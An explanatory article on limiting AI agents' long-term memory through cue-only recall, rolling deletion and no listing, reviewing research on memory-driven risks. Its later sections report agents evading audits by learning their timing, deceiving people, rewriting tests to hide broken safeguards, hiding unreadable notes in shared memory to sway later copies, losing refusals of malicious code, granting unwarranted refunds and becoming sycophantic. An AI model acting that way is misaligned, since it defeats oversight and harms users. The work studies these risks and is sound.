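# Long-term memory for AI agents that fades, is recalled only by cue and cannot be listed

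## What an agent's long-term memory is, and the three limits

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as reading e-mail, editing files or booking meeting rooms. Long-term memory is whatever lets the agent use information from earlier sessions. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call of the model to the next. Developers therefore build the memory outside the model, usually as a collection of saved texts that software can search.

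A developer can let an agent's long-term memory grow for years and give the agent access to all of it. A more restrictive design has three deliberate limits. The agent recalls a memory only when a cue, such as a piece of text or a situation, triggers it. Old memories drop out on a rolling basis, and the agent cannot list what it has stored.

### Weights, context window and store

An agent can hold information in its weights, in its context window or in an external store. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the weaknesses of each.

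The weights are the numbers that training sets inside the model. They hold general knowledge, such as what a purchase order is. They stop changing once training ends, so adding a fact from last Tuesday's meeting means training the model again, which is expensive and can erase earlier knowledge. Removing a fact is hard too. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) notes that information can sometimes come back after researchers thought they had deleted it from a model.

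The context window is the text a model can read at one time: its instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and the reply it is writing. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a maximum of a million tokens for several models (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills.

The window is also temporary. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins with a fresh one, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Within a long session, software often makes room by replacing older text with a summary, and Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, tested whether small facts survive this. Saha showed a coding agent ten invented facts once, such as a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, deleted the file they came from, and forced 108 summaries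 in one long session. The facts disappeared at the first summary and were absent from 106 of the 108. When software re-inserted the same ten facts from outside the conversation, they were intact after each of 138 summaries. The agent used a small model and was auditing files, a task that apparently had little to do with the facts, so the summaries may have dropped them for good reason. Still, a fact kept only in the conversation can be lost when older text is summarized.

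The store is the collection of saved memories outside both the weights and the window, such as a folder of notes or a database. Liang and colleagues note that searching it takes time and can return irrelevant text, but every memory is a separate record that somebody can read, date and delete. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates external stores strongest for tracing where a memory came from, controlling permissions and logging deletions, and memory inside the model weakest for auditing and deletion. All three limits depend on this difference. For example, there is no reliable way to put an expiry date on one fact in the weights.

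Memory requires more than a store and a search function. Han and colleagues distinguish it from plain document retrieval by the decisions it needs about what to save, when to correct or delete it, and how to settle conflicts.

### The life of one memory

For example, an agent might work as an office assistant, handling errands and scheduling for a company. On 3 March it reads an e-mail in which a colleague, Priya, mentions that a client, Tom Okafor, cannot eat nuts. In some products, the agent then decides to write a short text recording this event: "3 March: Priya says Tom Okafor cannot eat nuts." In others, the surrounding program writes the text automatically.

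A separate model then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The program stores the text, embedding and date as one record. Some systems also store other information. In *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation of a town with 25 characters, each observation had an importance score (Du, 2026, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*).

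The session ends and the context window empties, but the record stays. Weeks later, on 10 April, a manager asks the assistant to order lunch for the Okafor visit, and that request is the cue. The program computes the request's embedding, finds the records with the nearest embeddings (the exact scoring varies), and copies the texts of the best few into the context window. The model then reads the line about nuts just as it reads the manager's request, without receiving the embeddings.

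Recall copies a memory and leaves the original in the store. The assistant might use the copy to write something new, such as "nut-free menu for Okafor" in its notes on the order. If the program saves that note too, the note is a derived copy: a summary or inference made from a memory and saved separately, with its own date.

Du puts the whole loop into two expressions, which look like this with the time subscripts simplified:

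*a* = π(*x*, R(*M*, *x*), *g*)

*M*′ = U(*M*, *x*, *a*, *o*, *r*)

*M* is the store, *x* the current input and *g* the agent's goals. R reads from the store. The model, π, chooses an action *a* based on the input, whatever R returned and the goals. U then produces the next state of the store, *M*′, from the old store, the input, the action, its observed result *o* and any reward signal *r*. In a good design, U can summarise, merge duplicates and delete as well as append. Cue-only recall and the ban on listing restrict R and any tool that could bypass it, while rolling loss is a rule inside U.

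### Events, facts and skills

Agent designers borrow their names for kinds of memory from psychology. DeChant credits Endel Tulving with distinguishing episodic memory, the memory of events one took part in, from semantic memory, the memory of facts. For the office assistant, "on 3 March Priya wrote to me about Tom Okafor's lunch" is episodic and "Tom Okafor cannot eat nuts" is semantic. Procedural memory is memory of how to do something, such as the steps for filing a large expense claim. An agent can keep a procedure in its store as a script, but *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* also locates procedural memory in the weights and in the agent's program code, where an expiry rule on the store has no effect.

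The kinds of memory age differently, so it is hard to make one expiry rule work for all of them. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) treats the 2023 framework as the field's standard reference but criticises it for grouping events and facts under long-term memory with no difference in how they persist. The paper argues that a fact should stay until newer evidence replaces it, while an experience should decay unless it has become a lasting habit. The rule for facts seems right for the allergy, which does not go away after seven weeks.

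In one of Du's examples, a user corrects an agent's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent condenses the three events into a preference for day-month-year. Suppose every record expires after 50 days. The record of the first correction expires on 24 February and that of the last on 23 March. The preference also expires on 23 March if the agent saved it on 1 February. But if the agent saves the preference again each time it comes up, it can remain indefinitely after the records of the corrections have expired.

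### The three limits, stated exactly

In cue-only recall, or associative recall, the agent receives only the memories most similar or most strongly linked to the present cue. The program usually returns the k best matches, which is called a top-k rule. A memory can be linked to the cue without similar wording. In *RippleMem* (2026), recall starts with a search by meaning, a search by shared words and a match on structured details. A controller then picks promising memories from the results and follows their associations to find what is missing. For example, the nut allergy could lead to the name of the assistant who manages Okafor's diary.

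The agent can supply the cue by typing a search, or the situation can supply it. Saha built a system of the second kind for programming, which shows a warning about a file when the agent first touches that file. In two test runs, the warning appeared at that moment both times, with no false alarms in 75 logged checks. In a run where recall was left to the agent, it had the same notes in the store and memory tools that worked, but made no memory calls in 114 turns. This single run of one task shows that agents can ignore their stores, but is little evidence of how often they do.

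Rolling loss means that memories continuously disappear or weaken through age, disuse or lack of room. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) groups the methods by whether they use a memory's creation time, how often the agent retrieves it, or how important it seems. A memory can weaken without disappearing. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) describes designs that lower a memory's priority in search over time but leave its content in storage, and repeated recall can raise the priority again. A low-priority memory is hard for the agent to retrieve, but anyone who reads the database directly will find it intact.

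The ban on listing means the agent cannot retrieve all the contents of the store, or an index of them, without a cue for each item. The ban also covers an index because a list of titles reveals most of what a store is about.

None of the three limits implies another. For example, if a program deletes notes older than 50 days from a folder, the memory fades, but an agent that can open the folder can still list the remaining notes. Anthropic's memory tool already lets an agent list its memory directory with a "view" command, which returns files and subdirectories up to two levels deep. The agent could still do this if an expiry rule deleted old files.

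The reverse case, a permanent store that the agent reaches only by cue, is close to an existing product. Letta makes software for building agents, and its *Archival memory* describes a store with no practical size limit, where the agent can insert texts and search them by meaning. Agents in its examples hold more than 30,000 memories. The agent has no list command, but the search accepts a page number. If the ranked results run through the whole store, the agent could still list its memories by entering one vague query and paging through the results.

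A system can also have cue-only recall without a ban on listing, or the ban without cue-only recall. Saha's system shows the agent a compact index of notes at launch and delivers the full text of a file warning only on its cue, so the agent can still list much of the store by title. An agent that receives the twenty newest memories every morning, whatever its task, has no list but is not recalling by cue.

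### Limits on the agent and limits on the operator

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its store. The agent's limits need not apply to the operator. Developers who use Letta can list, update and delete the memories that their agents can only insert and search. Letta's *Best Practices* describes the agent's inability to modify or delete memories as a deliberate guard against agents "forgetting" things. Anthropic also offers developers an interface for listing an agent's stored memories and for retrieving, changing or deleting each one by its identifier.

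DeChant proposes a similar split as a safety principle. Users should be able to read, add and delete an agent's memories, but the agent should not be able to edit existing ones. The rule against editing concerns how memories are written, so it is separate from the three limits here, and a designer could adopt them with or without it.

Of the three limits, rolling loss is the hardest to apply to the agent alone. The operator can keep a list command that the agent lacks and can read the store without a cue, but actually deleting a record removes it for everyone. An operator who wants the agent to forget a record but auditors to have access to it needs a second copy that the agent cannot reach.

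### An example store

Suppose the office assistant's program writes 200 memories every day and deletes each one after 50 days. The store grows for 50 days and then stays at 10,000 memories, because the program now deletes as many as it writes. At 50 tokens each, or a couple of sentences, they take up 500,000 tokens, half of the largest window that Anthropic describes. Without deletion, the store would reach 20,000 memories after 100 days and fill that window.

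The manager's full request on 10 April is to order lunch for the Okafor visit next Thursday and book room 4B. Four memories are relevant to it.

| Memory | Age | With full access | Under the three limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Okafor cannot eat nuts | 38 days | Found through the index | Recalled by the lunch request |
| Finance has capped lunches at £18 a head | 8 days | Found through the index | Recalled by the lunch request |
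| Room 4B has a leaking ceiling and is closed until May | 3 days | Found through the index | Recalled at the booking step |
| The usual caterer came forty minutes late for visitors | 60 days | Found through the index | Deleted on 31 March |

With full access and no deletion, the assistant reads the titles of all 20,000 memories, including those about everything else the office has done since January. It opens any that mention Okafor, catering or rooms and finds all four it needs. It then orders a nut-free lunch from a different caterer, within the cap, and proposes another room.

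Under the limits, the program searches with the lunch request and returns five memories: the allergy, the price cap and three old sandwich orders that don't help. The note about the ceiling leak stays in the store because it has nothing to do with lunch. When the assistant turns to booking 4B, the booking becomes a new cue, and the search returns the note in time. The memory of the caterer being late is gone, so the assistant may well order from the same firm again.

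Search is often harder than in this example. Du points out that an agent's immediate input is often a poor query: someone who asks "Why did that crash?" needs a log from two sessions ago, and the log may not resemble the question. If Finance had written "hospitality ceiling, £18" and the search had missed it, the assistant would have overspent even though the memory was in the store. The assistant couldn't have checked for a gap either, because without a list of its memories, an agent can't tell whether a memory was missed, was deleted or never existed.

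## Why limit it: the argument about untested abilities

The three limits make the office assistant worse at its job. The main reason to accept that is that an agent's memories may lead it to do things nobody checked for when testing it. In steps, the argument is:

1. Developers test an agent before it has any memories of its own.
2. Once in use, the agent collects memories of events that nobody can foresee.
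3. It can recombine the episodes it recalls into new plans.
4. It may therefore come to do things that no test covered.
5. An agent with less access to its memories has less to recombine, so it is less likely to do such things.

DeChant makes the middle part of this argument, about unforeseeable memories and new plans. He mainly proposes giving users control over the store, and doesn't ask for memories that fade or that only a cue can bring up. No published work appears to propose all three limits together. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default for agent memory. An operator could follow that recommendation with a short expiry date and a delete button, and still let the agent read everything in the store.

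### Testing comes before the memories

Safety institutes test a fixed version of a model, which is meant to be the version people then use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that the result holds until the developer's next update. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* says that many alignment techniques also assume a single model that doesn't change.

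What a model does depends on the text in its context window as well as on its weights. An external memory store leaves the weights as they were when evaluators tested the model, but recall adds text to the context that the evaluators never saw. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post about agents that go on learning in use, describes this as the loss of a "last-mover advantage". Until now, safety measures have come after the learning, but a model with memory continues to learn after they are in place.

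Developers could test an agent with memories in place. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fisac and colleagues had agents write notes during harmless tasks, then loaded the notes into fresh sessions with different tasks. The first premise therefore describes a common practice that developers could change. However, invented memories may not be a good substitute for real ones. Alex Mallen argues in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), written for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, that a developer might be able to build a synthetic memory bank as large as a real one but still be unable to simulate how a real one develops. In a real one, old memories affect which new ones the agent saves and keeps, over a long chain of causes. Developers could avoid this problem by repeating the audit on the real store while the agent is in use, but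 Mallen worries about the staff time this would take, since the auditing team may already be busy with the next model.

Of the three limits, only rolling loss makes the testing problem a little easier. The example store stops growing on day 50, so the store at the end of a 50-day trial has the same size and covers the same length of time as the agent's store on day 500. A permanent store would hold 100,000 memories by day 500, and no trial of practical length would produce a store like it. The 50-day trial is still only a partial test, because it can't reproduce the content of later memories and because derived copies may carry older material forward.

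### Events nobody can foresee

What an agent remembers depends on what people and other AI agents do around it. DeChant concludes that nobody can know the contents of its memory before it is in use, and that those contents will keep changing.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about individual memories. Nobody testing the office assistant could have known about Tom Okafor's allergy, but they could have expected some clients to have allergies, and a test with fifty invented clients would probably have covered his. The premise is more convincing for rare events, such as a manager granting a strange exception or a stranger sending an e-mail designed to mislead the assistant. It is also convincing where agents learn bad habits from the job itself. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares agents with people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about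 how they spend their time. Developers can keep tasks like that out of training, but they don't choose the tasks that customers give agents.

None of the three limits changes what goes into the store, so a developer worried mainly about bad memories getting in would do better to filter what the agent saves. Rolling loss does limit how long the damage lasts, since a misleading memory from 3 March is gone on 22 April unless the agent has copied it into a newer one.

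### Copying an episode and combining several

DeChant bases his third step on psychology. According to some theories, people plan by recombining elements of different remembered episodes to suit a new situation. Patients with damage to brain regions involved in memory are unusually poor at imagining the future, and the scenes they describe lack detail and coherence. If agents use memories in the same way, he argues, their plans will be hard to predict.

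His example is a household robot that sees its owner go to the apartment next door to borrow sugar. Later, when someone asks it to bake cookies, the robot tries to do the same. It hasn't understood that the owner got the neighbour's permission before going in.

The robot in this story doesn't really recombine anything. It copies a single episode and leaves out a condition. *The Memory Trap* gives a small formal version of that mistake. Suppose that acting directly is right in one context, *c*₀, and harmful in every other. A full note keeps the context and a shortened note drops it:

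*m*(full) = (act, *c*₀)  *m*(gist) = (act, any context)

If an agent follows its notes exactly, shortening the full note raises its rate of harmful actions from zero to P(*x* ≠ *c*₀), the share of situations *x* that fall outside the original context. If the neighbour has offered sugar on one baking day in twenty, a robot with the shortened note walks in uninvited on the other nineteen. In the paper's experiments with current models, permission to skip confirmation during minor coding chores sometimes led agents to skip it on high-stakes tasks.

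Cue-only recall does little to prevent such mistakes, because "bake cookies" is the kind of cue that brings up the sugar episode. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) defines contaminating content as content that is relevant to the task but incompatible with a safe response, so a good search will tend to find it. The paper also distinguishes how often recall brings up such content from how often the agent then acts on it, and limits on memory can lower only the first of these.

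Some kinds of fading could make things worse. A program that ages its memories by shortening them may turn "the neighbour invited the owner in and gave her sugar" into "sugar next door", the shortened note from the formula, so deleting the whole record is safer than shortening it.

Recombination proper takes at least two memories, and in this case the number of possible combinations does support the argument. A store of 10,000 memories contains about 50 million pairs. Checking one pair a second would take 19 months, and each day's 200 new memories would add about 2 million more pairs. Almost all of them are harmless, such as a sandwich order paired with a leaking ceiling. But suppose that one memory records that the finance director approves invoices under £500 without reading them, and another that a supplier is happy to split a large bill into small ones. Someone who knew both could get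 round the spending rules, yet a reviewer who read the memories one at a time might well pass both, because each is an ordinary office fact.

All three limits affect which memories an agent can combine. Under rolling loss, two memories made more than 50 days apart are never in the store together, so by day 100 the store has a quarter of the pairs that a permanent one would have. Under cue-only recall, the agent can combine two memories only if both come up during the same piece of work. This restricts combinations less than it seems to, because a long task involves many cues. Forty searches returning five memories each could put 200 memories into the context window, using only 10,000 tokens. The ban on listing stops the agent from scanning titles for useful combinations, which may be the best argument for the ban.

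It is less clear how well today's models combine memories. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the 2026 series that includes the post on safety and alignment, Subramani and Arike judge that language models are quite bad at handling large amounts of interrelated detail in the context window. They think this limits how many new insights a model can produce and use unless its weights change too. If so, the recombination premise is weaker for an agent with a text store than for a person. But this is an impression of current models, and a designer planning for later ones shouldn't count on the limitation lasting.

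### Deception, retention and knowing when a test is on

"Untested abilities" can mean that an agent has become able to do something it couldn't do before, or that it has become inclined to do something it could always do. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, draws this distinction for test-time training, in which a model keeps training while people use it. Such training might enable a model to carry out a cyberattack it couldn't carry out before, or bring back a bias that its developer had removed. If memory is stored as text, the model's weights stay the same, so new abilities have to come from stored information, such as a password or a script that worked, but a single sentence may be enough to change the agent's inclinations.

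DeChant lists four risks of episodic memory: the unpredictability already described, deception, unwanted retention of knowledge and improved situational awareness.

An agent can tell a simple lie without any memory, by denying everything as a matter of policy. To keep up a deception for weeks, though, it has to keep track of what it did and what it told each person about it. As evidence, DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to break the law in a simulation. It engaged in strategic deception about three times as often with a text scratchpad for its reasoning as without one. That result is old, and a scratchpad used within one task is more like the context window than long-term memory. *The Memory Trap* reports newer experiments in which notes from legitimate repair work led agents to rewrite correct software tests, which hid broken safeguards. Those agents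 did have memories from earlier sessions, but they weren't keeping up a story over time, so DeChant's claim about long deceptions remains largely untested. Rolling loss would make a long deception harder to maintain, but cue-only recall would hardly interfere, since a question about the lie is a good cue for remembering it.

Unwanted retention is mostly a privacy problem. DeChant mentions a household robot whose owner uses it to spy on the rest of the family, companies that collect data through agents they rent out, and governments that search agents' memories for signs of political organising. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* advises operators to disable, encrypt or purge stored memory when they no longer need it, partly to avoid exposing private data. Rolling loss is a crude way to follow that advice because it works on a timer, so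 it keeps a secret for 50 days even if nobody needed it after the first day. The limits on the agent's own access don't protect the data from a government that demands the database from the operator.

Situational awareness is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. DeChant proposes that a model without episodic memory can have very little situational awareness. An agent with such memory could learn patterns in the timing or content of safety audits and use them to evade the audits.

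For example, if a security team tests the office assistant on the first Monday of every month, a 50-day store never holds more than two of those tests, while a permanent store holds twelve after a year. Two dates are poor evidence of a schedule, so rolling loss seems useful here. Patterns in content are harder to hide. If one e-mail turned out to be a planted test, a similar e-mail is a cue for that memory, and a single memory may be enough for the agent to recognise the new test. The agent might also recognise a test without any memory, because the task is odd. DeChant offers no experiment comparing situational awareness with and without long-term memory, so the size of the effect is unknown.

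### Saved beliefs and shared stores

A memory can change what an agent does without giving it a new goal. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) describes an agent whose values are to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. The agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or some AIs, and it saves that conclusion. Its values are worded as before, but it now applies them very differently. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

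This mechanism differs from recombining episodes, and a memory limit may not prevent it. The saved belief counts as a fact, so an expiry rule that exempts facts would not delete it.

Herd also writes that it would be ideal to prevent an agent from learning beliefs that shift its alignment, but that this learning is hard to separate from the kinds that make the agent useful. An agent that can remember which folder the reports go in can also remember how to hide its actions. Expiry dates and top-k rules avoid this problem by treating good and bad memories alike, so some good ones are lost. A filter that could tell the two apart would be better than any of the three limits, and the case for the limits depends partly on nobody having such a filter.

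Herd had little evidence in 2025. He pointed to anecdotes such as the "Nova" chats, in which a language model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but he said he hadn't looked into such claims closely. He knew of no agent then that directed its own long-term learning. Agents now write their own notes in ordinary products, so researchers can test the idea directly.

Mallen extends the worry from one agent to many copies of it that share a memory store. He imagines an AI that, in some contexts, dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a striking note in the shared memory, in a form that humans can't read, to make later copies care more. Over time, the copies might come to care enough to secretly interfere with the training of future models. Mallen argues more generally that an AI whose values favour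 long-term influence has a reason to pass those values on. This makes them more likely to spread than values that give it no such reason, and many of them are dangerous.

One of his countermeasures is to make agents more stateless. A developer can split the memory into several independent banks, run some copies without memory, limit the context, or periodically delete the memory or restore an earlier version.

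If the operator periodically deletes the whole store, the agent has no old notes left to copy. Under rolling loss, notes expire one at a time, and the agent has 50 days to rewrite each one before it expires. A note that prompts the agent to rewrite it can last for years, while ordinary facts about lunches and meeting rooms expire on schedule. Rolling loss might therefore leave the store with a larger share of self-renewing notes than it started with. An operator worried about Mallen's scenario should prefer an occasional full reset, or else make every derived copy inherit the date of its original. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knew of no clear concrete example.

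How serious these risks are depends on the kind of memory. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. It also distinguishes legible updates, which let a person read what the agent has learned, from inscrutable ones. According to the series, both distinctions are matters of degree, and the risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable, as they could be if the agent's weights kept changing in use.

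A text store combined with frozen weights is towards the safer end of both scales. The operator can read the memories and delete them all to get the tested agent back. Rolling loss tightens the bound by capping how much the agent can accumulate. The other two limits don't improve legibility, and they would do harm if the operator, like the agent, could no longer list the store. Plain text doesn't guarantee legibility either. Mallen warns that an AI might find it easy to hide misaligned messages in innocent wording, and that developers may give up text if other formats perform better.

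### Does less access mean fewer surprises?

An obvious objection to the last step of the argument is that a model capable of working something out once can do it again without remembering. Herd's case for giving agents memory contains a partial answer. He notes that developers want memory because working out the same thing repeatedly takes time and computing power, and the model may not succeed the next time. Both points also apply to harmful discoveries.

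How much forgetting helps depends on how rare the discovery is. If an assistant does 20 tasks a day and discovers a harmful shortcut in one task out of 1,000, a store that keeps memories for 50 days has a 63% chance of containing at least one such discovery at any moment, so forgetting has achieved little. If the shortcut turns up in one task out of 100,000, the chance is 1%, compared with 31% for a permanent store after five years. These figures assume that the agent doesn't renew the memory. Forgetting is therefore a defence against rare discoveries, while ordinary testing before release has a fair chance of finding the common ones.

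An agent can't work out some information again, such as the date of the last audit or what the assistant told Priya in March. DeChant's most useful claim for a designer may be that information about an agent's own past is the easiest kind to keep from it. Deleting knowledge from the weights is unreliable, and an agent with internet access can look up most public facts and skills. But its own history isn't in the training data or on the public web, so an operator who controls the store decides what the agent knows about its past.

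That holds only if the store is the sole record. Mallen points out that long-term memory can also exist implicitly, in shared codebases and workplace chat. The office assistant has access to e-mail, so after its memory of the nut allergy expires, it can still find Priya's message and its own sent messages. An agent with a strictly limited store but unlimited mail search still has a permanent, searchable memory. To get the benefit DeChant describes, the operator would have to limit tools such as mail search too, which would be quite a sacrifice for an office assistant.

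Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) made an earlier, blunter proposal for limiting access in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. They wanted developers to keep a general-purpose AI's memory and computing power at or below human levels. They estimated the brain's storage at no more than 10¹⁵ bits, assuming one bit per synapse, but recommended allowing an AI much less and considered anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe. They reasoned that an AI with a permanent offline copy of English Wikipedia, whose compressed text took up about 12 gigabytes, would have direct access to all human knowledge. They also wanted the AI to retrieve data more slowly than a human does and to hold only two or three pointers to long-term memories at a time, which is rather like a top-k rule with a very small k.

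Their size limit is out of date. At about four bytes per token, each of the office assistant's memories takes up 200 bytes, so the assistant would need nearly 700 years to fill 10 gigabytes. Its weights also already contain much of what is in Wikipedia. Because episodes take up so little space, a human-like limit for a modern agent would have to restrict how many it can reach. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledged that their design assumed general AI would come from imitating the brain with neural networks, that such heavy constraints might make general intelligence impossible, and that the approach could never produce a safe superintelligence.

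Forgetting can also remove instructions that keep an agent safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes how software that summarises a full context window can silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". It cites real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' explicit wishes. A rolling store could fail the same way. If a manager tells the assistant on 3 March never to write to clients without showing her the draft, and the only record is an ordinary memory, the rule lapses on 22 April. Rules like this belong in the fixed instructions that the program loads every time. The paper also cites a study that supports recalling little, in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% once the context passed 100,000 tokens.

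Another objection is that memory helps people supervise agents. Despite his warnings, DeChant expects agents to do more and more work that no human can watch, so people will have to rely on records of what the agents did. These records can show whether somebody has misused an agent, and explaining why an agent acted as it did requires an accurate history of the action. Under rolling loss, an investigator who hears about a problem after 60 days finds nothing in the store, and the agent can't explain what it did either. Keeping a second copy outside the agent's reach answers the objection as far as untested abilities are concerned. But that copy also keeps the private information that the expiry date was supposed to remove, so an operator can't get the full benefit for both privacy and auditing from the same deletion rule.

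### Other reasons to let an agent forget

Some arguments for forgetting are unrelated to testing. The philosopher Ali Boyle argues that a machine that never forgot would be socially dangerous and cognitively inefficient. Forgetting smooths relations between people, she writes, and memory needs it to work properly. She also doubts that a finite system could store and process everything.

Rice Business reports simulations that support her point about efficiency. On tasks that were never repeated, learning agents with small memories did as well as agents with large ones. When the researchers restricted computing power, the systems with larger memories became too rigid to absorb new information well. This rigidity is a problem for systems that learn by changing their internal settings, so it may not apply to a language model that looks things up in a text store. If the store is too full, however,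 irrelevant memories crowd the search results.

Tkachenko (2024), in *Enforced Amnesia as a Way to Mitigate the Potential Risk*, considers the possibility that AI systems are conscious and suffer without anyone knowing. He argues that in every known information processing system, a past experience can affect the present only through memory. Blocking access to memory, or regularly resetting it, could therefore reduce suffering that comes from past experiences and interrupt a continuous identity that is prone to suffer. Neither measure requires first proving that the system is conscious. The proposal doesn't address suffering in the present moment, and it fits the three limits only loosely, since a cue can still bring back a bad memory. Someone who values a continuous identity would also count its interruption as a harm.

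One contributor to an AI safety forum also argues at length that forgetting may help an AI form stable values. The contributor says that people form convictions partly because old doubts fade. An AI that recalled everything with equal force would face every past counterexample whenever it made a decision, and it might never settle on any values. The contributor admits that a system that ranks its memories avoids this problem, and practically every agent memory in use does rank them. Herd, by contrast, thinks that an agent with a lasting memory might reflect on its beliefs and values until they become coherent and stable, and he warns that those values could be good or bad.

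## What experiments show when agents accumulate memories

If the argument for limiting memory is right, an agent with a store of memories will sometimes do things that the same agent didn't do in testing. Researchers can check this by running one model with and without memories and comparing its behaviour. DeChant called for such tests in 2025, and researchers have since run several. Some involve agents that learn from their past tasks, and others involve chat assistants that remember what a user has told them.

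### A coding agent that refused less

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent did three rounds of work on 50 real software bugs and condensed its experience into strategies for later tasks. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, once without memory and once with the accumulated strategies and memories in its context window.

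Without memory, the agent refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%). With memory, it refused 87 (54.4%). Successful attacks rose from 1 (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). In the other 40 cases with memory, the agent wrote code that fell short of a successful attack. The model's weights did not change, and the memories came from ordinary bug fixing.

DeChant had suggested that recalled memories might cause this by acting like examples in the context window. Researchers already knew that such examples can override a model's safety training, especially when there are several hundred of them. SE-Agent's prompt described its memories as coming from successful tasks, so the agent may have treated the next request as one more task to complete. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

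It also doesn't isolate the effect of the memories. The prompt without memory was a single line telling the model that it was a helpful coding assistant. The prompt with memory was much longer and encouraged the agent to learn from its past tasks and use what it had learned. The drop in refusals could come from the memories, the encouragement or the extra length. Wording certainly mattered, because refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1% when Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. The agent's behaviour was still far from what it had been without memory.

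SE-Agent received its accumulated memories with every request. Cue-only recall would have selected a few of them, but this might not have helped. A plain top-k rule returns the k best matches however poor they are, so even a request for ransomware, which doesn't much resemble a bug in a date parser, would still have retrieved k examples of finished coding tasks.

### Learning the wrong lesson from good ratings

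Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents copy actions that earned good ratings in the past, even when those actions are wrong for a new request. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three past successes and three past failures, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

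Across seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents with memory gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average, up from zero for every model without memory. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Telling the agents to treat memories as reference material lowered the average to 51.4%.

The zero is less impressive than it looks. In the prompt the researchers print, the AI judge has to decide whether the assistant's memory led it to an inappropriate decision. If the judge answered the same question for the runs without memory, it was almost certain to say "no". In the customer-service example, the agent's instructions also defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more, which gave it a reason to please people. The researchers wrote the experiences by hand, so the cases show what models do with misleading memories, but not how often ordinary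 work produces them.

A smaller experiment let the memories build up naturally. A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. It behaved stably until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

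The test used only ten requests, so each one moves the score by ten percentage points, and one series of 100 rounds can't show how common such collapses are. It is also unclear what kind of customer was rating the agent. The evaluator's instructions in the paper's appendix are for a drone sale, and they reserve high scores for sales staff who lie about what the drone can do. If the refund simulation used a similar rule, the agent was learning from customers who rewarded misconduct.

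The refund case does show a problem with rolling loss. In the example store, a record of one bad refund would disappear after 50 days. But the agent in the experiment also received a success rate for each type of action, calculated from many episodes. If the program keeps that rate as a running total, the bad refund continues to influence the agent after its record is gone. To prevent this, an operator would have to recalculate the rate from the surviving memories each time one expired.

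### Assistants that remember the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant that remembers a user's opinions has more to agree with, and Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured how much difference this makes. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. Later the model answers a question to which that belief would give the wrong answer. The measure is:

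sycophancy = (questions where the model switches to the user's wrong answer) ÷ (questions it gets right with no context)

The researchers compared a model that could read the whole earlier conversation with one that received only memories of that conversation. Three commercial products, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, extracted the memories. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Sycophancy on science and medicine | Sycophancy on moral questions |
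|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Other models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8% with Mem0.

Less access to the past doesn't always make a model safer. On the moral questions, Mem0 gave the model an average of 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens, and the model did far worse with those than with the full conversation. Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extraction, which tended to keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's corrections. In a set of runs where the assistant had challenged the user's mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 was 42.1%, hardly lower than the 43.7% when the assistant had supported it. With Zep, which seems to keep more of the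 assistant's side, sycophancy was 24.8% when the assistant had supported the mistake and 15.7% when it had challenged it. When the user had admitted the mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 was only 6.9%.

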